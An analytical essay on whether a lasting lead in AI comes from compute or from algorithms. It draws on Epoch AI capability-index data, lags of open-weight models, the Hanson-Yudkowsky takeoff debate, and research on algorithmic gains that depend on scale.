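# Compute Advantage and Algorithmic Advantage as Sources of a Lasting Lead in AI

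## Compute, algorithms and what counts as a lead

An AI developer can be ahead because it has better methods or because it has more computing power. Most developers near the front have some of each, but the two advantages are worth distinguishing because rivals acquire them differently. A rival can learn a method by reading about it, hiring someone who knows it, or studying a model that another developer has released. To add computing power, it needs money for chips, as well as buildings and electricity to run them. For any lead in AI, one can therefore ask whether it rests on methods or computing power, and which one rivals could obtain sooner.

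Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute, argues for a common view in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He says that ideas spread in months or even weeks, so lasting advantage goes to whoever has the compute, skilled people and organisation to use them. He compares AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for nearly a century, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, because the materials are scarce and governments can withhold them. AI methods spread at least as easily as the physics did. Within weeks of the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, outside programmers had adapted versions of it working.

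Dotterrer himself points out that the comparison with enriched uranium has limits, because AI chips are sold commercially in much of the world and their supply keeps growing. A lead in machines is therefore vulnerable too. His argument about ideas also depends on methods becoming known outside the laboratories that develop them. He cites techniques that laboratories published, but a laboratory that kept a method secret would keep that part of its lead for as long as the secret lasted.

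### Compute and its uses

Compute is the computing power used to build, study or run AI systems. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in chips. Companies own many kinds of chip, so analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total computing power.

Developers use compute for final training runs, experiments and inference. Final training runs produce the models that developers release. Experiment compute covers all other research and development, including tests, failed runs, generating training data and training models that are never released. Inference compute runs models after training, either for customers or for the developer's own work.

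The final training run can account for a modest part of a developer's total compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than training runs or inference. The estimate relies on press reports, since outsiders cannot see OpenAI's accounts. If the estimate is right, compute and algorithmic advantages are somewhat harder to separate, because a developer with more chips can test more ideas.

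### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI's data on two models give a sense of its size. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, with 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many. DeepSeek-V3 still scores higher on Epoch AI's index of general capability, 133 against 126.

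Epoch AI estimates that new training techniques and better data cut the cost of developing a model of a given quality by about a factor of three each year. Over the 21 months between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, that would come to a factor of about seven, so the pair fits the trend reasonably well. But it is only one pair, and the figures leave out what each company spent on earlier experiments.

The compute-equivalent gain of a better method is the factor by which compute would have to grow to give the same benefit. If a new method does with one chip what the old one did with three, its compute-equivalent gain is three. This puts ideas and machines on a common scale, and effective compute is the product of the two:

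effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the methods

Suppose laboratory A has ten times as many chips as laboratory B, but B's methods are three times as efficient as A's. Effective compute is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If B's chips and A's efficiency are each set to 1, A has an effective compute of 10 × 1 = 10 and B has 1 × 3 = 3. A is ahead by a factor of about 3.3, despite its less efficient methods.

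If A learns B's methods, A rises to 30 and its lead over B widens to tenfold. If B instead acquires as many chips as A, B rises to 30 while A stays at 10, and B takes the lead. A lot therefore depends on which happens first. At the usual rate of progress, A would need about a year to find a threefold improvement even without copying anything from B.

The multiplication is a simplification because a method's usefulness can depend on scale. Some methods help only developers that already have a great deal of compute.

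### A score, a lag and a decisive lead

People use the word "lead" for several things, but often they mean only that one model has a higher score today. Any single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI says the index gives more weight to benchmarks that carry more information and uses a statistical model to estimate each benchmark's difficulty from the results of the models tested on it. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it so that Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

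When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to about a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

A lead can also mean a time lag, the number of months a follower takes to match what the leader had. The lag that a score gap represents depends on how fast the best models are improving. Epoch AI found that the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The older kind of model had improved by 6 points a year. A seven-point gap therefore meant a lag of more than a year at the old pace, but means six months now. Similarly, the lag that a compute gap represents depends on how fast methods improve.

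A decisive lead is much stronger than an ordinary one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This definition depends on what the leader could do to everyone else, not on a score or a number of months. A looser definition, easier to apply to companies, counts a lead as decisive when it is so large and durable that rivals can no longer catch up or resist the leader's terms. Under either definition, a developer can top every benchmark for a year without having a decisive lead, if its rivals then close the gap and nothing irreversible happens in between. But a lead of a few months might be decisive if it allowed the leader to do something that rivals could not undo.

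### How close the rivals have been

Measured by score alone, leads have been short. Epoch AI tracked which model topped the index each day after GPT-4's release. GPT-4 led for almost a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, led between then and June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

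These figures count models, so they record a change of leader even when a company replaces its own best model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 succeeded it, and OpenAI as a company led for 194 consecutive days, from September 2024 to late March 2025. Later that year, OpenAI's o3-pro led for 58 days before the company's GPT-5 replaced it and led for 61. The website Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes between laboratories from March 2023 to November 2026, or roughly one every three months since Claude 3 Opus. That is slower than the turnover of models but still fast.

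Some changes of leader are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts a new leader whenever the top estimated score rises, however slightly. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, according to the news site ProPakistani. In data from the month before, the margin of error around GPT-5.5 Pro's score ran from about 156 to 167. If Epoch AI counted only statistically significant changes, several leads would last moderately longer.

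The most recent change of lead was clearer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, scored 174, against a previous record of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI had also just changed its statistics so that it can estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. It puts the chance that Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and than the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. These probabilities are more useful than a ranking for judging who is ahead, because a ranking would show Astra ahead in both cases without showing how certain that is.

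The time lag is easiest to see with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Their release marks when a capability that only the leaders had becomes available to everyone. Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best models by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index, from January 2023 to October 2025. Its later estimate, for 1 January to 28 May 2026, was four months and 8 points.

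The method used to estimate the lag leans towards a short one. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test significance, they randomly resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. When they required its actual estimate to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six. An eight-point gap at 14 points a year comes to nearly seven months, which is closer to the stricter result. By the rough conversion into task length, eight points would also mean that the best closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open models could, if that relation still holds.

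I would not read much into the move from three months to four, given how far the choice of test shifts the answer. <br>

Other measurements fall in the same range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, from Artificial Analysis, and found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. That is the lag on the day the open model appeared, when it is shortest. By then the best closed model scored 60 on the index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2. The gap between countries is larger. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

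As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, had no newer overall figure for how far open models lag behind closed ones. The newer entries cover single skills. In October, the best open model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. In September, open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found a somewhat shorter lag in cyber skills, of four to seven months, down from six to ten.

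### What the index misses

Such an index can only rank models that someone has been able to test. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons. A developer might be months further ahead than its public products suggest, in which case open models would lag by more than the index shows. A model also needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and a highly specialised system can score low despite being excellent in its own field.

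Saturated tests are another weak point. Epoch AI explains that when models score close to 0% or 100%, a benchmark is little help in telling which is better, since a wide range of abilities produces nearly the same result. This most affects the top of the table, where few questions are still hard for the strongest models. The new statistics have not settled the matter. Tim H (2026) claimed on 17 November, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, that the scores depend on how the calculation handles perfect results.

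Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. This would raise their scores on public benchmarks but not on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found the same general trend in both kinds of benchmark, but the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from how the tests are run. To keep a private benchmark secret, testers often run open Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a model scores lower if the host runs it badly.

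A score also doesn't show why a model is ahead. Working out how much of a lead comes from algorithms and how much from compute requires knowing how much compute went into each model. Epoch AI's tables have estimates for many of the open models, such as 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. The training compute entry is blank for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, all closed models near the top of the index that spring.

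## The case for a lead built on better algorithms

Better methods can give one developer a lasting lead only if three things are true. A few ideas have to bring very large gains, because small gains would not make up for a rival's extra chips. The developer that finds such an idea has to keep it private. It also has to find its next idea before its rivals work out the previous one.

### The debate of 2008

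Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, disagreed about most of this in a series of blog posts about self-improving AI in late 2008. The posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected a fast, local jump in capability that would take weeks or hours, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, opens with that claim. But much of the argument was about how ideas work, and it applies to companies full of people too.

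Yudkowsky's case rested on insight, which he defined in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, with Newton's calculus as his example. He thought that programmers with insights into intelligence might gain sudden advantages over those without them. A few weeks later he wrote that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that "Architecture is mostly about deep insights." He also expected a well-designed mind to need less data and fewer computing operations than a human does, so a small group of programmers could teach it at first. In *Hard Takeoff* he added a reason for the gains to arrive all at once. Computer hardware had advanced much further than AI theory, so whoever got the theory right would already have powerful machines to run it on.

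He had held a version of this view for ten years. In *Re: Singularity*, a September 1998 mailing list message, he argued that general relativity fits into two sentences but is still one big insight rather than many small ones.

Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 described how people could use computers to improve their tools, then use the better tools to make further improvements. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. It had the right ideas years before almost anyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" that build up in a large community of makers and users.

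He then listed factors that make the best competitor much better than the others. The gap grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, which he called lumpy design. It shrinks when competitors can see each other's work and share standards. Hanson thought that farming and industry had produced less dominant winners than the origin of life, mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with all of these factors and added others. He focused mostly on how differently the competitors are designed, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and how much past wins help it win again. He thought these explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't.

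Hanson and Yudkowsky ended their debate still disagreeing about how much of intelligence is architecture and how much is accumulated content. Yudkowsky took the visible flaws in human thinking as a sign that large improvements were available. Hanson agreed that improvements existed, but replied that this doesn't show how easily anyone could find many of them quickly.

Neither man foresaw the AI that companies went on to build. Hanson expected uploaded human brains to come first, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls less likely now that machine learning has progressed so much faster. Yudkowsky has since conceded that AI scaled and generalised sooner than he had told Hanson it would. Neither mistake settles their disagreement about ideas. Hanson told AI Impacts, a research group that interviewed him, that he would change his mind if he saw examples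 of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

### Whether a few ideas bring large gains

The Transformer is an obvious candidate. Google researchers published this neural network design, which lets a model weigh every part of a text against every other part at once, in June 2017. Their paper reported a record result for a single model translating English into French, after three and a half days of training on eight chips. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) examined which innovations were used in the ten largest language models with public documentation. Google's innovations, including the Transformer, appeared most often, about three times as often as OpenAI's.

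Reasoning models are the other strong candidate. OpenAI trained the first of them, o1, with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, while o1 solved 74%. At least in mathematics, this was a very lumpy advance in Hanson's sense.

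But o1 also depended on much earlier work. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that language models do better when a prompt leads them to write out their steps. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and OpenAI needed a strong language model to apply it to. On Hanson's view, o1 was the latest of many small contributions from many laboratories. A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that the last contribution matters more than its share of the total, since a machine missing one necessary part may not work at all.

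Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, took a position between the two after talking to Hanson. It thought a few insights could more plausibly help an AI learn quickly in many areas than directly make it good at all of them. On this view, a few learning methods could produce a very complicated system. The Transformer fits this description fairly well. Its design is short enough to describe in a paper, and nearly all the knowledge in a language model comes from its training data.

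The strong version of Yudkowsky's claim still has supporters. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay about a possible successor to today's language models, estimates that taking that successor from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence would require perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. For comparison, it cites *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models need millions of person-years to cover the same distance. The essay concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. Its counterexamples, such as a new shape of baseball bat that appeared in 2025, come from fields where far less money was at stake. Nobody has built the successor, so no actual example supports the estimate yet.

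Even a large idea may not offset a rival's advantage in chips. Algorithmic efficiency usually improves threefold a year, so a developer would need an idea worth about two years of the field's ordinary progress to cancel a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

### How long the ideas stayed private

A few big ideas can be hard to keep secret. If the important idea fits into two sentences, one departing employee can take it to a competitor. Thousands of small insights are much harder to steal. Yudkowsky said that general relativity takes years to understand, and the same might be true of an AI method that is easy to state but hard to make work. Still, the know-how that Hanson described may be harder to copy, and it tends to build up in large organisations rather than small teams.

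In a short exchange about secrecy, Hanson said that if an AI took two years to pull ahead and others noticed after one, the world would have a year to stop it. Yudkowsky replied that "Keeping security for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of."

For the Transformer and for reasoning models, the dates of public release show how long others took to follow.

| Method | Developer | Model or paper | Date | Months after the first |
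|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google | *Attention Is All You Need* | June 2017 | 0 |
| Transformer | OpenAI | GPT | June 2018 | 12 |
| Reasoning model | OpenAI | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| Reasoning model | DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning model | Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 2.5 |
| Reasoning model | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 3.2 |
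| Reasoning model | DeepSeek | R1, with open weights and a paper | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| Reasoning model | xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 5.2 |
| Reasoning model | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 |

The Transformer took longer to spread even though Google had published it, so the twelve months measure how long a rival took to build a notable language model on a published idea, not how long a secret lasts. Other researchers were using the design for translation well before then. The Transformer also became the kind of shared standard that Hanson had in mind. Yudkowsky expected AI systems with different architectures to have great trouble trading what they had learned, but most large developers adopted the same architecture, so an improvement that one of them publishes is fairly easy for the others to try.

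OpenAI tried to keep o1's method secret. It hid the model's raw reasoning from users, giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons. But its announcement also said that it had used reinforcement learning and that results kept improving with more of it, so rivals knew which approach to pursue and that it worked. DeepSeek, which soon became famous for its low reported training costs, released a preview of its own reasoning model within ten weeks and published its method two months later.

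DeepSeek probably had a head start. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published a reinforcement learning method for mathematics that it later used to train R1. The ten weeks therefore partly reflect how close DeepSeek already was. Even a laboratory that keeps an idea completely secret can lose its advantage if someone else finds the idea independently.

A high score also doesn't prove that a model's developer has learned the method. A follower can gain some of a stronger model's ability by training on that model's outputs (distillation). In this case, though, DeepSeek's paper described a method that others could try, so the idea itself was public within about four months of o1.

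### Finding the next idea first

A leader whose secrets always leak can stay ahead if it finds new ideas fast enough. Suppose that each idea multiplies efficiency by g, that rivals need L months to learn it, and that the leader finds a new one every D months. If the rivals find nothing themselves, the leader holds about L/D ideas that nobody else has, and

lead in methods ≈ g^(L/D)

Suppose each idea triples efficiency. If the leader finds one every three months and rivals need six months to learn it, the leader is two ideas ahead and nine times as efficient as its rivals. If it finds only one a year, it is three times as efficient for six months and then level with its rivals for the next six. The lead keeps growing only if the leader finds ideas faster over time or keeps them from rivals for longer.

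Yudkowsky expected discoveries to speed up once an AI could do AI research, since each better method would make it a better researcher and shorten the wait for the next. *Hard Takeoff* compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who spends the interest gets steady growth, y = m × t, while someone who reinvests it gets compound growth, dy/dt = m × y. Hanson didn't see why an AI would gain more from improving its own methods than a team of people gains from building its own tools, as Engelbart's team did.

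Google invented the Transformer but did not find all the ideas that came next. Cottier and colleagues credit OpenAI with key innovations in prompting and in instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. But Google had published the Transformer, so it was never trying to protect a series of secret discoveries.

OpenAI came closer to the pattern with reasoning models. It led Epoch AI's index for 194 days, nearly three times as long as DeepSeek needed to produce a preview of its own reasoning model, so the lead did not end as soon as rivals had the method. Partway through that run, on 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger successor to o1, one day after Google released its first reasoning model. But OpenAI said that it had used about ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, which means that it had mostly extended its lead by applying more compute to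 the same method. The run ended on 25 March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, three weeks before the public could use o3.

### Methods that nobody outside has seen

The best objection to all these dates is that they cover only the ideas that became known to others. A laboratory might hold methods that it has never announced and no rival has found. Those methods would have the longest lags of all, but they would appear in no table. Leaving them out would make the typical lag look too short, just as averaging the ages of people who have already died would underestimate how long people live in a town where most people are young.

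Estimates based only on leaked methods could greatly understate how long algorithmic secrets last. Suppose a laboratory finds ten important methods at about the same time. Two years later, six have leaked, each after four months, and four are still secret. The average for the leaked methods is four months. The average for all ten is at least (6 × 4 + 4 × 24) / 10 = 12 months, and this minimum rises for as long as the four stay secret.

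Research on who invented what also misses unpublished methods. Cottier and colleagues traced each innovation to its earliest publication, then looked for it in developers' papers about their models. The data stop in June 2023, by which time OpenAI had already released GPT-4 with a report that gave no details of its architecture or training method.

The history of o1 suggests that the hidden period can be longer than the public one. Reuters reported in November 2023 that researchers at OpenAI regarded a project called Q* as a possible breakthrough, partly because it could solve school-level math problems. In July 2024 it reported that the project had been renamed Strawberry and aimed at better reasoning, and o1 came out that September. If Q* was an early form of the method behind o1, OpenAI had the idea at least ten months before it released the model and about a year before DeepSeek's preview.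 The dates in the table would then understate the lead in knowledge by a factor of about five. The real figure could be smaller, because the reports rely on unnamed sources and an early result is not a finished method.

The leaders' secret methods can account for only a limited lead, at least in the products they sell. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by roughly four to seven months, depending on the test, and many of their developers publish how they work. That gap reflects everything the leaders have and the open developers lack, including secret methods, extra compute and better data. A secret worth several years of progress would produce a much larger gap, unless the leaders kept it out of the models they release. The gap could understate the leaders' advantage, however, because some open developers may have narrowed it through distillation, which means training on the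 closed models' outputs.

Frequent changes at the top of the rankings are weaker evidence. They would be hard to explain if one laboratory had a huge secret advantage and used it. But several laboratories could each hold different secrets of about the same value, which would keep their scores close even if they shared very little.

The most direct evidence of hidden methods would be reliable figures for the compute behind each closed model. If a model did much better than published methods could with the same compute, its developer would probably know something that others didn't. Outsiders can sometimes estimate a company's total compute from its chips and electricity use, but they don't know what share goes to a single training run. Low prices are another hint, since a laboratory with a more efficient method could charge less, though it might also charge less because it was willing to lose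 money.

It would also help to know what happens when researchers change jobs. Anthropic started in 2021 with many former OpenAI employees, and two years later Cottier and colleagues estimated that its Claude 2 had the third-largest training run on record. If laboratories founded by departing researchers regularly catch up much faster than others with similar budgets, what the others lack is probably knowledge that the founders brought with them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that the leading laboratories guarded their secrets poorly, which suggests that they had secrets worth taking. Court cases, or papers that describe work finished years earlier, could eventually supply the dates that the current record lacks.

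### Why copying favours whoever has the most compute

Secret methods could keep a large developer ahead, but they are less help to a small one trying to overtake it. The usual argument against a small developer holding first place is that its breakthrough might put it ahead for a while, but the larger one will copy the method, run it on far more chips, and move ahead again.

*Hard Takeoff* uses the same reasoning for another purpose. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that suddenly acquires 10,000 times as much computing power. Each improvement it then makes to its code has more effect because it applies to all of that computing. He meant this as a reason to expect one AI to pull away from everything else. If two companies learn the same algorithmic improvement, the argument implies that the one with more machines gains more.

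The formula from earlier shows what a follower would have to do. If the leader has R times as much compute, the follower stays in front only while

g^(L/D) > R

If each idea is worth a factor of three, a follower with a tenfold compute disadvantage has to stay slightly more than two ideas ahead, because 3^2.1 is about 10. If the leader learns each idea after four months, as happened with reasoning models, the follower needs a new one every 1.9 months, more than six times the whole field's normal pace. If the follower could keep each idea to itself for two years, which Yudkowsky thought feasible, one every eleven months would be enough. Even then, the follower would need ideas that the leader didn't find on its own in the meantime, and the leader has more chips to search with.

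The reasoning models fit the reply, although they are only one case. DeepSeek was the first to follow OpenAI, but Google took the top place on Epoch AI's index. Google had more chips than almost anyone, although its first reasoning model came a month after DeepSeek's preview. The Transformer is a similar case. Google invented the design, but by 2023 OpenAI had used it to build GPT-4, a stronger system than PaLM 2, Google's most recent large model. On the estimates that Cottier and colleagues used, GPT-4 took about three times as much compute as PaLM 2.

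The strongest version of Yudkowsky's argument requires a laboratory with few resources and a great secret, and neither case involved one. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a critical post about his views, questions his apparent belief that a small organisation could beat Google to human-level AI. It quotes a 2011 debate with Hanson in which he called the problem deeply confusing but thought its answer was probably not very complicated. If he was right, a small team could in principle find the answer first, and might do something irreversible with it before anyone copied it. If the method needed a large computer, the team would also have to get one without giving the secret away.

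A leader can also be slow to copy. It may not believe the follower's results, or it may have committed its chips to a training run that uses the older method. Each month of delay helps the follower, as a month of secrecy would. The arithmetic also omits methods whose value depends on scale.

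## Algorithmic gains that appear only at large scale

Some methods help a little, or even do harm, in a small training run but help enormously in a large one. The assumption used so far, that a threefold improvement in method triples the effective compute of any developer that learns it, doesn't hold for these scale-dependent innovations. A developer with few chips can read about one on the day it appears and still get only a fraction of the benefit, so part of what looks like a lead in methods is a lead in compute.

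### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress cannot show gains that appear only at large scale. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's errors from its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the amount of text it trains on. They then added the date to the formula, assuming that each passing year makes every parameter and every word of text count for more, by a percentage that is the same for models of all sizes.

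In the formula's best fit, the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. Extending that rate over 2014 to 2023 implies that better methods had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute budgets grew about a million-fold over the same years.

Ho and colleagues note that no gain in their data reaches even 10,000-fold, so the 22,000-fold gain was never observed directly. They also warn that some recent methods might bring little or no benefit at small scale. Because training budgets grew every year, a single method whose benefit grows with compute would produce much the same data as a steady stream of new methods. They also tried models in which the scaling law itself changed over time, and these fit the data almost as well.

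The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 estimate, calls this assumption clearly false. He acknowledges a critic's argument that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The assumption is especially problematic for judging who is ahead, because it rules out any lead in methods.

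### A gain that changes with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) expresses an algorithmic gain as a function of scale instead of a single number. Suppose the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and the new method needs C / f(C). Then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain at that scale. A method with f(C) = 2 everywhere halves the compute needed at every scale. If f(C) is 2 at 10¹⁶ operations and 50 at 10²², reporting either number alone would be misleading.

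They first tested how much the known improvements help small models. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and all the modern refinements, replaced the refinements one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. The target loss was 5.3, which is about as bad as guessing among 200 equally likely tokens.

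None of these refinements was worth as much as four times the compute. The largest gain, equivalent to 1.87 times the compute, came from moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. A better procedure for adjusting the parameters was worth 1.67 times, a newer way of encoding each token's position 1.44 times, and a newer activation function 1.17 times.

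The gains also overlapped. When the team reversed four refinements together to recreate something close to the 2017 Transformer, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, whereas the separate gains implied a 3.55-fold loss. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. Reversing one refinement at a time makes it look more important than it is, because the rest of the model no longer suits the older component.

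The small-scale experiments explained less than a tenfold gain. Published estimates for methods the experiments did not cover added less than another tenfold, so together they account for less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain.

### The widening gap between two designs

The explanation they found is mostly one change of design. Before the Transformer, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes on the same web text. Their Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. For each design, the loss followed a simple curve:

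loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, and A is a constant. The exponent α says how quickly extra compute reduces the rest. It came to 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. To find the gain at each scale, one sets the two losses equal and solves for f:

f(C) = k × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ k × C^0.28

Here C is the LSTM's compute and k is another constant. The gain nearly doubles each time C grows tenfold. If the two exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the gain would be the same at every level of compute.

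On the fitted curves, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute developers used in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives about 77 times. The 2017-style Transformer's exponent is 0.089, close to the modern version's, so refinements since then have mostly shifted the curve without making it steeper.

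The other scale-dependent change is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most extra compute into bigger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times as much compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that both should grow at about the same rate, which is known as Chinchilla scaling. Switching to this rule brings almost no gain at 10²⁰ operations, where the two rules give similar models, but at the very largest scales the gain grows roughly with the square root of compute.

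Gundlach and colleagues then combined the gains at 2023 compute levels. Switching from the LSTM to a Transformer under the old budget rule contributes a factor of 352, and the new rule contributes another factor of 3.7. Everything else they considered contributes about 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes together contribute a factor of about 1,300. Because gains multiply, it makes sense to divide the credit by logarithms, which gives these two changes about 88% of it (log 1,300 / log 3,360).

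That still leaves a factor of about 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000. The gap may be wider, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the 22,000 as covering 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014. Halving the required compute every eight months for 11 years would give a factor of about 93,000.

### What one method is worth to two developers

Suppose a small developer can use 10¹⁵ operations and a large one can use 3 × 10¹⁶, thirty times as many. A Transformer reaches losses of 5.3 and 4.4 at roughly these amounts, so the gains of 7.9 and 29 apply. The table converts each developer's compute into the amount an LSTM would need for the same result.

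| Who uses the Transformer | Small developer | Large developer | Large developer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 30× |
| Only the small one | 7.9 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3.8× |
| Both | 7.9 × 10¹⁵ | 8.7 × 10¹⁷ | 110× |
| Only the large one | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 8.7 × 10¹⁷ | 870× |

If the small developer invented the Transformer and kept it secret, it would still be behind by nearly a factor of four. It would have almost caught up had the Transformer been worth 29 times as much compute at every scale. Once the large developer learned the method, its lead would be more than three times what it was before the Transformer was invented. Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that larger players gain more.

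The figure of 110 depends on measuring the lead in LSTM compute. Measured in Transformer compute, the large developer is still thirty times ahead, as it was at the start. But thirty times as much compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 27% with Transformers, compared with about 20% with LSTMs. So a method that both developers know can increase the advantage from the same difference in chips.

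The choice of baseline also changes how fast methods seem to improve. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each token. Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year. But if mixture of experts is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every scale, the growth measured against ordinary Transformers is zero. The leading companies all use Transformers already, so growth measured against LSTMs doesn't show how far ahead of each other they are.

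A developer whose compute budget stays flat falls behind even if it learns every new method. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses earlier estimates from Gundlach and colleagues to compare flat and growing budgets. From 2017 to 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold for training runs that grew with the field, doubling about every seven months. It rose only 155-fold for runs held at 10¹⁸ operations, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM, which a developer can do only once.

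### Methods that work at any size

Some improvements help small developers too. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided methods into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. Among the compute-dependent methods, they estimated from published results that the Transformer gave the same gain as using 20 to 50 times as much compute, and mixture of experts the same gain as using seven to 11 times as much. Each compute-independent method gave the same gain as using less than twice as much.

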